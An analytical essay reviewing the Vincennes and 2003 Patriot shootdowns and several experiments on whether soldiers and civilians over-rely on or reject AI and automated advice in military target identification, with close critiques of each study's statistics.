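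The F-14 label probably came from a genuine military signal that the crew matched to the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor had a separate transponder display, which picked up replies only from a distance that he set by hand. He left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while Flight 655 flew towards the ship. The investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground there had sent the Mode II reply, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried it to the Vincennes. Several crew members also believed the ship's signals-intelligence team had reported an F-14, which a member of that team denied. They may have thought two sources supported the F-14 label when only the stray transponder reply did.

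An operator then added "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on a large screen. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so the best evidence against the label appeared only on the smaller console displays.

The tactical information coordinator, who passed reports about aircraft to the officers in charge, queried the transponder again and received only Mode III. Another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The crew still kept the label. They could explain away the missing Mode II signal because fighters did not always send it. The later simulator research that included Patriot officers suggests that people tend to keep an early view when they can explain away later evidence.

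The crew also treated the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. They sent five of their nine warnings on a military emergency frequency, although ships' crews had been briefed that commercial aircraft would not answer there. They sent the other four on the international emergency frequency, which the investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor during the climb.

### Scenario fulfilment

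In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The investigators asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the difference. The two experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", the unconscious distortion of evidence to fit a scenario one already believes. In their account, the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, so he perceived the dive that an attack would involve.

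Scenario fulfilment goes further than discounting contrary evidence. An officer who discounted the altitude might have said, "It's climbing, but it could still attack," whereas the coordinator reported evidence that did not exist.

The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. The specialists arrived after the hearings had ended, and the investigators said only that distortion "may have" played a major role. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator mixed up the aircraft's range and altitude, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. His testimony fits this quite well. He remembered an altitude of about 11,000 feet until the aircraft was 11 miles away, and 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Someone who mistook miles for thousands of feet would see a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate the coordinator reported. Both explanations could be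 true, since a person who expects an attack has less reason to question a falling number.

The question is harder to settle because several crew members recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner reached that altitude only as it fell, about 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

Nobody corrected the false reports. Captain Rogers's air-warfare adviser had the right altitude on his console but passed on the wrong one. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Rogers relied on the adviser because he thought his operators were better trained than he was to read the consoles. Three people therefore appeared to support the report of a descent, although the adviser and Rogers had only repeated or accepted what the coordinator said.

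The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crowe thought they were unlikely to have decided the outcome, citing the investigation's conclusion that the first came only about 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. General George Crist, who led the US command for the region, thought the adviser's final report might have been pivotal. If the coordinator remembered the ranges correctly, he began reporting a descent at about the moment Rogers turned the key.

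### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units had orders to defend against ballistic missiles and could also protect themselves from anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged their missile defence a substantial success because they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

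*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Patriot system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, investigated the shootdowns at the request of an Army general worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation".

The classification mattered because it made the threat look more urgent and hid a strong reason not to fire. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane while Iraq's air force was grounded. Patriot operators could apply that reasoning only if they knew the object was an aeroplane. According to MIT Technology Review, they saw icons representing the computer's conclusions, so looking at an icon again gave them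 no independent check on the classification.

Operators had few independent sources to consult. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the military transponder system for identifying friendly aircraft, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not reliably share information, and some batteries had a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.

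The largely automatic operating procedure suited an attack by many missiles, when waiting for a person to examine each one could be fatal. But this war had about 41,000 friendly flights and only nine engagements of ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, for example, an error rate of one in a million would mean mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile twice.

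These errors were rare among all observations but made up a large share of the times units fired. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft.

### Training that taught trust

Operational tests before the war had shown that the software could misclassify what it tracked. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not include warnings about it. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", which Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had strengthened. Crews became good at the fixed drills they practised, but had little practice in deciding whether the software was wrong. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

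According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

Some operators did have doubts. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, as saying that its crew saw false missile tracks and wondered whether they were real. Some of these tracks were friendly aircraft. Training may therefore not have removed crews' doubts, but only discouraged crews from acting on them, though Riggs described only one battery.

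Less public evidence exists about what individual Patriot operators were thinking than about the Vincennes crew. The Defense Science Board warns that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, and its summary does not give timings for either shootdown or say whether a person approved each launch. Hawley set out to explain how the Army reached a point where such incidents were likely, and did not reconstruct each operator's actions.

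### Two different failures of reliance

| | Vincennes | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Officers accepted colleagues' reports instead of reading their consoles | Crews probably accepted the software's classification, as their training encouraged |
| Missed cue | The steady climb and the lack of further Mode II replies | Unclear, since friendly aircraft could not always identify themselves |
| False assumption | An aircraft that ignored warnings was probably hostile | The software would not mistake an aircraft for a missile |
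| Stressor | A gun battle, noise and very little time | Fear of missile attack and pressure to fire early, though the exact timings are unclear |

The Patriot shootdowns fit the definition of a commission error if a person approved the launches, because the units then acted on wrong automated advice. On the Vincennes, officers deferred to one another and the F-14 label came from a misinterpreted transponder reading, so that case was not mainly one of automation bias.

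The Vincennes crew ignored a measurement, the aircraft's altitude, whereas the Patriot crews were dealing with a machine's interpretation of its measurements. A radar can track an object's height and speed accurately while the software mislabels the object. Saying that the Vincennes crew trusted the machine too little and the Patriot crews trusted it too much leaves out this distinction. Operators ordered to trust Patriot less would still not have known which part of its output to doubt.

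The two crews would also have needed to check their information in different ways. The Vincennes adviser could have glanced at his console in a second or two. A Patriot operator needed evidence from outside the system, such as another unit's radar or a list of friendly flights, and the poor communication links made that hard to get, however careful the operator was.

### Hindsight and the organisation

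People who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how obvious the warning signs were beforehand. Flight 655's altitude was one of many numbers on the ship at the time, though in hindsight it looks like the most important. The crew also had good reasons to fear an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, Flight 655 would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would probably have acted the same way.

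To limit hindsight bias, we can ask how well each cue distinguished an airliner from a fighter, regardless of what the aircraft turned out to be. Suppose a hostile fighter would ignore warnings 95% of the time, and an airliner with a busy crew 80% of the time. Suppose a fighter about to attack would be climbing steadily 20% of the time, and an airliner on this route 95% of the time. If both are equally likely at first and the cues are independent, silence raises the probability of a fighter only to 54%, and the steady climb then lowers it to 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why the climb deserved more weight than the silence.

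The crew of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provides another partial check, because they judged the same aircraft without knowing what would happen. Two of them thought it was an airliner, and their captain decided it was no threat. But the Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying towards it. The captain based his decision partly on how far away the aircraft would pass and on the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, so he may not have recognised the aircraft as an airliner.

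A stronger objection is that the organisation explains more than individual bias does. The "assumed enemy" label came from a Navy rule, and the Navy's screens omitted altitude. Rogers had rearranged the usual duties, leaving a less experienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check. The ship's warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Missing flight schedules are a weaker explanation, because the identification supervisor looked at a schedule when the aircraft appeared. It listed Flight 655's departure time as 9:50, but the flight left 27 minutes late, which made the schedule less useful. The investigators did find that ships lacked current information about airline traffic, and each ship normally kept its only suitable civilian radio on the emergency frequency, so it could not also listen to air traffic control.

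These organisational causes explain why a wrong label was likely and hard to remove, but they do not fully explain why an adviser with the right altitude in front of him did not read it. The rules and screens made bias more dangerous, and a better screen might have made it harmless. Crowe recommended displays that would separate vital information from the rest, and a research programme on them followed.

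The organisational explanation is even stronger for Patriot. The system misclassified two aircraft of different types as two kinds of missile, and the known weaknesses in software, communications and training affected many units. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had taught them.

Organisational explanations can suffer from hindsight too, because an inquiry that starts with a disaster will find faults in almost any organisation. But testers had reported Patriot's misclassifications before the war, and exercises had exposed the weakness of Mode IV, so both problems were known before the shootdowns.

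Organisational explanations can also protect the people in charge. The Vincennes investigators were examining their own armed forces and found no negligence by any American sailor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* still reports criticism of one officer, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. A U.S. Department of Defense memorandum then withdrew an administrative censure of someone whose name is blacked out.

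## Experiments in which people follow wrong AI advice about targets

Investigators could not establish what individual Patriot operators thought when the software classified an aircraft as a missile. In an experiment, researchers can ask for a person's own answer first, then give wrong advice and see whether the person changes that answer. Three studies have done this with simulated military targets. In one, people changed their answer more than half the time when a robot randomly disagreed with them. In another, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong advice much less often than civilians of the same age. The difference between the two results is smaller than it looks, partly because the researchers measured different things.

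### Random advice on simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether a drone should fire a missile. Each of 12 rounds began with eight aerial photographs of buildings, shown for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on a photograph meant enemies, and a tilde meant civilians. One photograph then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire.

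The robot disagreed with participants in half the rounds, whether or not they were right. It had told them that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were correct. To make the stakes feel real, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was risky too.

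| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Firing decisions that went against the first identification after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
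| Identifications reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Holbrook and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy as about 20%, by which they mean percentage points. Accuracy fell by 18 points in the laboratory and 24 online. The figures for firing reflect extra pressure, because the robot gave its opinion again just before participants decided whether to fire.

If students' first answers were equally accurate whether the robot agreed or disagreed, the laboratory averages imply that they deferred to it about 53% of the time when it was wrong and 72% of the time when it was right. They therefore kept some ability to tell good advice from bad.

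The online averages are harder to reconcile. Someone who is right 65% of the time and reverses 67.3% of answers at random would end up right about 45% of the time. Participants were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, so they should have done better than that. Their reported final accuracy of 41.3% makes sense only if their first answers were unusually accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed, or if the researchers calculated the two accuracy figures differently.

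The participants who gave way were not necessarily foolish, because an unsure person who believes that an adviser is better at the task has a good reason to defer. In the laboratory, students who changed their answers initially had an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, though they gave these ratings afterwards and may have been justifying their decisions.

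The robot's behaviour also gave them little reason to change that belief. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time in about four rounds out of 12. There would be six or more disagreements about 16% of the time, so six disagreements are only weak evidence of a bad robot. The experiments therefore show that a robot with no track record can lead people to reverse most of the decisions it disagrees with, but not that people ignored clear signs of unreliability.

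Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident, although the robot's agreement was random.

These experiments provide limited evidence about automation bias for two reasons. Participants could not check the robot's answer, because the symbol had disappeared and they had to rely on memory. Jovchevski and colleagues use a definition that requires accessible evidence against the advice, and under that definition following the robot would not count as automation bias. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger.

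### Civilian identifications and human-like robots

In both experiments, participants were less willing to reverse their decision when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues report this difference as a coefficient in a statistical model and do not give separate reversal rates, so its size is hard to interpret. They think participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. If soldiers share that reluctance, an AI that mistakes civilians for enemies would mislead them less often than one that mistakes enemies for civilians.

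But this protection may depend on whether the person has already decided that the potential targets are civilians. An analyst who opens a ranked target list sees the machine's "enemy" label first, and may have no earlier judgement to defend.

The researchers expected a more human-like robot to have more influence. In the laboratory, half the students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot and half with a projection of it. Those who worked with the physical robot found it slightly more intelligent but did not change their decisions more often. Online, each participant worked with one of three virtual robots. Participants reversed 67.9% of disputed identifications with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its verdicts in a text box.

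Conversation therefore seems to have mattered slightly more than a human appearance, though all three robots changed people's minds about two-thirds of the time. If these results carried over to military systems, removing the systems' human-like features would do little to prevent over-reliance.

### The AI-knowledge curve

People who know a little about AI might rely on it more than people who know nothing or people who know a lot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested this idea by surveying 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

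In their theory, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it. People who know a little feel they understand AI before they have learned its limits, so they rely on it too much. People who know a lot can tell when it is useful and when to question it. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first had five untimed practice rounds, with feedback on each answer. In ten further rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hard or impossible to see. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training"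 or as still going through it. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI into a background score. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest score had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. That chance rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% at the highest score.

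The fall in switching at high background scores is the least well supported part of the curve. The model's published coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but roughly three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31. For most participants, the model therefore predicts more switching as background increases, although the unadjusted averages peak near the average score of 0.22. The 16% figure seems to describe a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the same coefficients give about 19%. The quiz on AI had only two questions, and only 25 people answered both correctly.

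A larger problem is that the curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right. It therefore cannot establish that people relied too much on the AI when the rate rose from 20% to 25%, or that their judgement improved when the rate later fell.

Another result does suggest that people with more AI background judge the advice better. Among people who did poorly in the practice rounds, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This comparison measures whether the advice helped, but only for less skilled participants, and people who know more about AI may differ from others in many other ways.

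Skill at identifying aircraft also affected how people responded to the AI's advice. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement. Those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The most skilled group also paid more attention to the description of the AI, switching about 20% of the time when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing.

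People switched about three to four points more often in the harder rounds. This is consistent with the idea that pressure increases reliance, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the time limit may not have been the cause.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used the same aircraft task in *What is Human in Judgment?* to compare 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians. They surveyed the cadets, who came from a compulsory course on international relations, in May 2025. The civilians were members of the nine-country sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The average age was about 22 in both groups, but 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

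Kahn and colleagues tested for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. A statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice scores estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Most of the difference between the two pairs of figures comes from their different denominators rather than from the adjustments.

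The lower figures give the share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, in which people followed wrong advice. The model used only trials with wrong advice. If half the advice was wrong, as the random design implies, leaving out the trials with right advice doubles the lower figures and brings them very close to the model's estimates.

| Trials counted | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Civilians who followed wrong advice |
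|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Trials with wrong advice, assuming half | 20 of 258 (7.8%) | 143 of 796 (18.0%) |
| Trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer, estimated from practice scores | 20 of 199 (10%) | 143 of 414 (35%) |

The last row estimates how often people who first had the right answer switched to a wrong one. It excludes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, because wrong advice could not change their answer. The estimate assumes that first answers in the easier trials were as accurate as those in the practice rounds, where cadets got 77% right and civilians 52%. The time limit may have made first answers less accurate, in which case the true percentages would be higher.

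On this measure, the civilians' rate is closer to the 53% implied by the averages from Holbrook's laboratory experiment. The cadets still do much better, although their result is based on only 20 errors, and the model's 95% confidence interval for them runs from 4.4% to 12.1%. The difference between the groups remains statistically significant in the model, which accounts for several answers coming from the same person, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the simple comparison of trials.

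Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians', because cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, while the civilians' rates were almost the same for both. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not help anyone in this experiment because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. The cadets also changed their answers less often overall, so some of their resistance to wrong advice may have been a reluctance to change their minds.

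The overall rates of switching are unclear. The paper's text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, but its tables give 14% and 23%, with no explanation for the difference. The cadets' rate is lower in both.

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, even though their average score for trust in AI was slightly higher (0.61 versus 0.59). Questionnaires about trust would not have predicted this difference. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and also more worried about its dangers, and a single score can hide that combination.

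### Why the aversion figure is unreliable

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was about equally common in the two groups, and much more common than automation bias in both. These figures probably include many trials in which the participant did not reject any advice.

According to the paper, the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials is too high for that. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds. That gives about 519 trials with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, compared with 1,592 in the analysis. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was randomly right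 half the time, the AI should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these trials.

The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the advice matched the first answer. Suppose a cadet correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, the AI agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer. If the researchers counted every failure to switch after correct advice as a rejection, they would have classified this sensible decision as algorithm aversion.

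The size of the figures supports this explanation. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, the 229 cases of "aversion" make up 89% of them. All 229 could be real rejections only if the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 89% of those trials, but they got 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians' 718 cases would likewise be 90% of their trials with correct advice.

If the researchers counted this way, the study cannot show whether cadets were more or less averse to AI than civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but counting trials where the participant and the AI agreed would be a more basic problem. This problem would not affect the number of times people followed wrong advice, since those cases counted only if people changed their answer.

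### How far the results apply to combat

Across the three studies, researchers chose only the cadets for their military background, and the cadets were not yet officers. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) quotes Horowitz as saying that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also did not vary training, so it cannot show that training made the difference. A study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel instead found strong aversion to AI advice, according to its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

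The participants may have been unusual even among cadets. The course director emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points, and fewer than half completed the survey. Cadets who volunteer for so small a reward may be more conscientious than their classmates, or more interested in AI.

The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many more people had used AI tools by 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the groups are still comparable because identifying the aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and because the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But Horowitz and Kahn proposed in the earlier study that experience with AI changes how people respond to its advice, so the three-year gap could matter. The statistical model adjusts for AI background only as a straight-line effect, which would miss most of a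 curve that rises and then falls. It also doesn't adjust for nationality, although the civilians came from nine countries.

None of these participants was in danger. Survey respondents had a few seconds to identify an aircraft but faced no consequences for getting it wrong. In the drone experiments, people could take as long as they liked over the final photograph, and Holbrook and colleagues concede that the task was not especially stressful. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether fear or exhaustion would make people follow wrong advice more often.

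Participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may also have made them more independent than an analyst who sees the software's label first. They had no time to become complacent in 10 or 12 rounds without feedback. The advice was right only about half the time, whereas a fielded system might be right for days, and people tend to check a reliable machine less as they get used to it.

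The studies did not test omission errors, because no participant had to find a target that the machine had missed. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, and in the drone task the robot gave advice in every round. Omission errors were common among the aided students in the 1999 flight task. A cadet who rejects every false "enemy" label might still overlook an enemy aircraft that the software never marks.

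## Experiments in which soldiers reject or discount AI advice

Soldiers may also reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. A study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel found this pattern in decisions about whether to approve strikes. Studies of Australian trainee officers and senior American officers also found little sign that soldiers simply obey AI. But rejecting advice is a mistake only if the advice was good, and most of these studies can't show whether it was.

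### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI decision-support system for targeting, then ran two experiments in which military personnel judged simulated strikes. The target intelligence came from either AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The researchers wanted to know whether personnel would defer more to the AI than to a human analyst because it seemed objective, or less because they had doubts about its limits and about who would answer for its errors.

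A replica of the kind of screen an operator would see is more realistic than a sentence telling participants that "an AI" recommends a strike. But it does not reproduce the rest of the job, such as the hundreds of earlier approvals or the superior waiting for an answer.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily on the word of human intelligence officers than on that of an AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and that this is "a single study with clear limitations". The paper's abstract, which Schneier reproduces, reports only that the extra detail reduced the aversion to AI. Neither account gives the size of the original gap, so it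 is unclear how much it would matter to a commander.

The effect of the extra detail can also be interpreted in more than one way. A reader's comment beneath Schneier's post says it was the second experiment that supplied explanatory data, with three pieces of source data for each strike. If the first experiment had none, the comparison between less and more detail is between two experiments, and other differences between them could explain part of the change. The gap may have closed because participants approved more of the AI's strikes once they saw the evidence, or because they approved fewer of the human officers' strikes when the evidence looked weaker than they had assumed.

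A preference for human advice also doesn't rule out automation bias. Suppose human officers and an AI each make 20 wrong recommendations, and participants approve 18 of the officers' and 14 of the AI's. They trust the AI less than they trust the officers, but they still approve 70% of its mistakes. Comparing two advisers shows which one people prefer, but not whether they checked the evidence behind either one's advice.

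### Australian trainee officers and labelled video

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy decided whether to shoot people shown in video clips. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and used a mouse to aim a remote weapon that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In one setting, a person holding a rifle or a camera came out of a cabin towards a soldier. In the other, a person with a gun or a phone walked past a soldier. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they knew that some civilians in the area carried weapons.

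Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and correct or incorrect labels in the style of Athena AI, software that detects and names objects in video. The researchers used the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement to determine the correct decision for each clip, so they could test whether the labels helped.

Neither the presence of the labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference. Dobos and his co-authors conclude that the trainees relied on their own eyes. One reason may be that the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

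In the cabin scenes, what the trainees saw seems to have misled them. The published coefficients come from a statistical model of how likely participants were to decide correctly. If it was a standard logit model, as is usual for this kind of analysis, they imply the following rates of correct decisions.

| Cabin scene | Person held a rifle | Person held a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer footage | 93% | 29% |
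| Poorer footage | 82% | 14% |

The trainees shot most of the people who were holding cameras. Dobos and colleagues suggest that future simulations should include less obvious decisions, but the decisions in the cabin scenes can't have been very obvious.

A correct "camera" label could have helped the trainees a great deal here, but they apparently made little use of it. Still, the experiment measured the labels' effect too imprecisely to show that it was zero. Given the margin of error, the rate of correct decisions on correctly labelled camera clips in the clearer footage could be anywhere from about 22% to 38%.

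The model could also have missed an effect on how readily trainees fired. If the labels made them more cautious, they would have done better when the person held a camera and worse when the person held a rifle, and the two changes could cancel out. Checking this would require reporting the effect of the labels separately for armed and unarmed people.

Ignoring the labels was sensible in this experiment, even though it meant ignoring the correct ones. Right and wrong labels were equally common, so a trainee who always followed them would have been right about half the time. In the clearer cabin footage, the trainees' own judgement was right about 61% of the time.

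### What senior American officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will choose its future generals and admirals from such officers. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate each feature's separate effect.

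Each officer read nine descriptions of the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. When he repeated a description, the officers gave the same answer 87% of the time.

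Civilian casualties had the largest effect on trust. The highest level reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, or about 1.2 points on the original scale. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between humans and the machine. Whether an adversary or an ally was also using the technology made no clear difference.

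The officers attached conditions to their trust in AI, but their ratings were fairly favourable on average. On a scale with a midpoint of 0.5, average trust was 0.59 even for fully autonomous systems, and 0.47, close to neutral, for the highest level of civilian casualties. Lushenko nevertheless takes the results as a sign that officers remain sceptical of AI.

The descriptions also told the officers how many civilians had died, which nobody knows when deciding whether to strike. A low rating may therefore reflect disapproval of the result more than doubt about the system. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology that one expects to perform reliably, but his respondents made no decisions and received no advice. He also acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

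### An aid that can recognise only friends

Some aids give one kind of answer that soldiers should nearly always accept and another that they should treat with caution. In 2009 Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands published an experiment on a simulated combat-identification aid of this type. When a soldier points the device at someone, it queries that person's transponder. A reply means "friend", but no reply means only "unknown", because the person could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed.

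If a soldier meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and 80% of the friends have working transponders, the device returns "unknown" for 60 people, of whom 50 (83%) are enemies. With 20 enemies and 80 friends, it returns "unknown" for 36 people, of whom 20 (about 56%) are enemies. A soldier who fires less readily at an "unknown" in the second case is using the device well, although someone who counted only shots might conclude that the soldier distrusted it.

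Wang and co-authors told half of their 24 participants how reliable the device was. Those participants' readiness to shoot matched its reliability more closely than the others' did. Across the experiment, people who trusted the device more also relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not predict their reliance. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link between those beliefs and reliance.

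### Why the results differ

The experiments that found over-reliance and the ones that found rejection asked people to do different things.

| Participants | Task | When advice came | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US students and adults | Recall whether a photograph showed enemies, then decide whether to fire | After a first answer | Reversed 58–67% of the answers that a robot disputed |
| West Point cadets | Name an aircraft as friendly or hostile | After a first answer | Followed about 8% of wrong AI advice |
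| Israeli personnel | Approve a strike | At the start, as the target intelligence | Approved fewer strikes on AI advice than on human advice |
| Australian trainees | Shoot or hold fire | Alongside the video | No significant effect of labels |
| Senior US officers | Rate trust in a described system | No advice | Civilian deaths reduced trust the most |

Timing alone does not explain why people reject AI advice. The students looking for a camouflaged soldier mostly preferred their own judgement when the machine's answer came second, but the drone-strike participants also answered first and often deferred to the machine. The Israeli personnel saw the recommendation first and were reluctant to follow it.

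The other information people had to compare with the advice may matter more. The participants in the drone task had only a fading memory of a photograph. The Australian trainees could watch the person throughout the clip, so they felt less need for a label, even when their own judgement was poor. The Israeli study compared AI with human intelligence officers, whereas the drone task had no human adviser. The two results are compatible, because a person could defer to a robot most of the time and to a respected colleague even more often.

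Approving a strike also involves more than identifying a target. When survey participants classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, researchers can count both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but an officer who approves strikes has to decide how certain to be, given the harm a mistake would cause. According to the reader's comment on Schneier's post, the Israeli participants approved more strikes if they felt vengeful towards the adversary, were men, or held conservative political views. These characteristics have little bearing on whether a target is genuine, so approval rates seem to reflect values as well as beliefs about the intelligence.

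Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. This could explain the Israeli result, in which the gap between human and AI advice was widest for strikes with high collateral damage. But the gap can widen even if nobody's opinion of the AI changes.

Let *p* be the probability that the target is genuine, *b* the benefit of hitting a genuine target, *h* the harm of hitting a wrong one, and *c* the expected harm to bystanders, which occurs either way. If holding fire counts as zero, a strike is worth approving when

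*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* − *c* > 0, which means *p* > (*h* + *c*) / (*b* + *h*).

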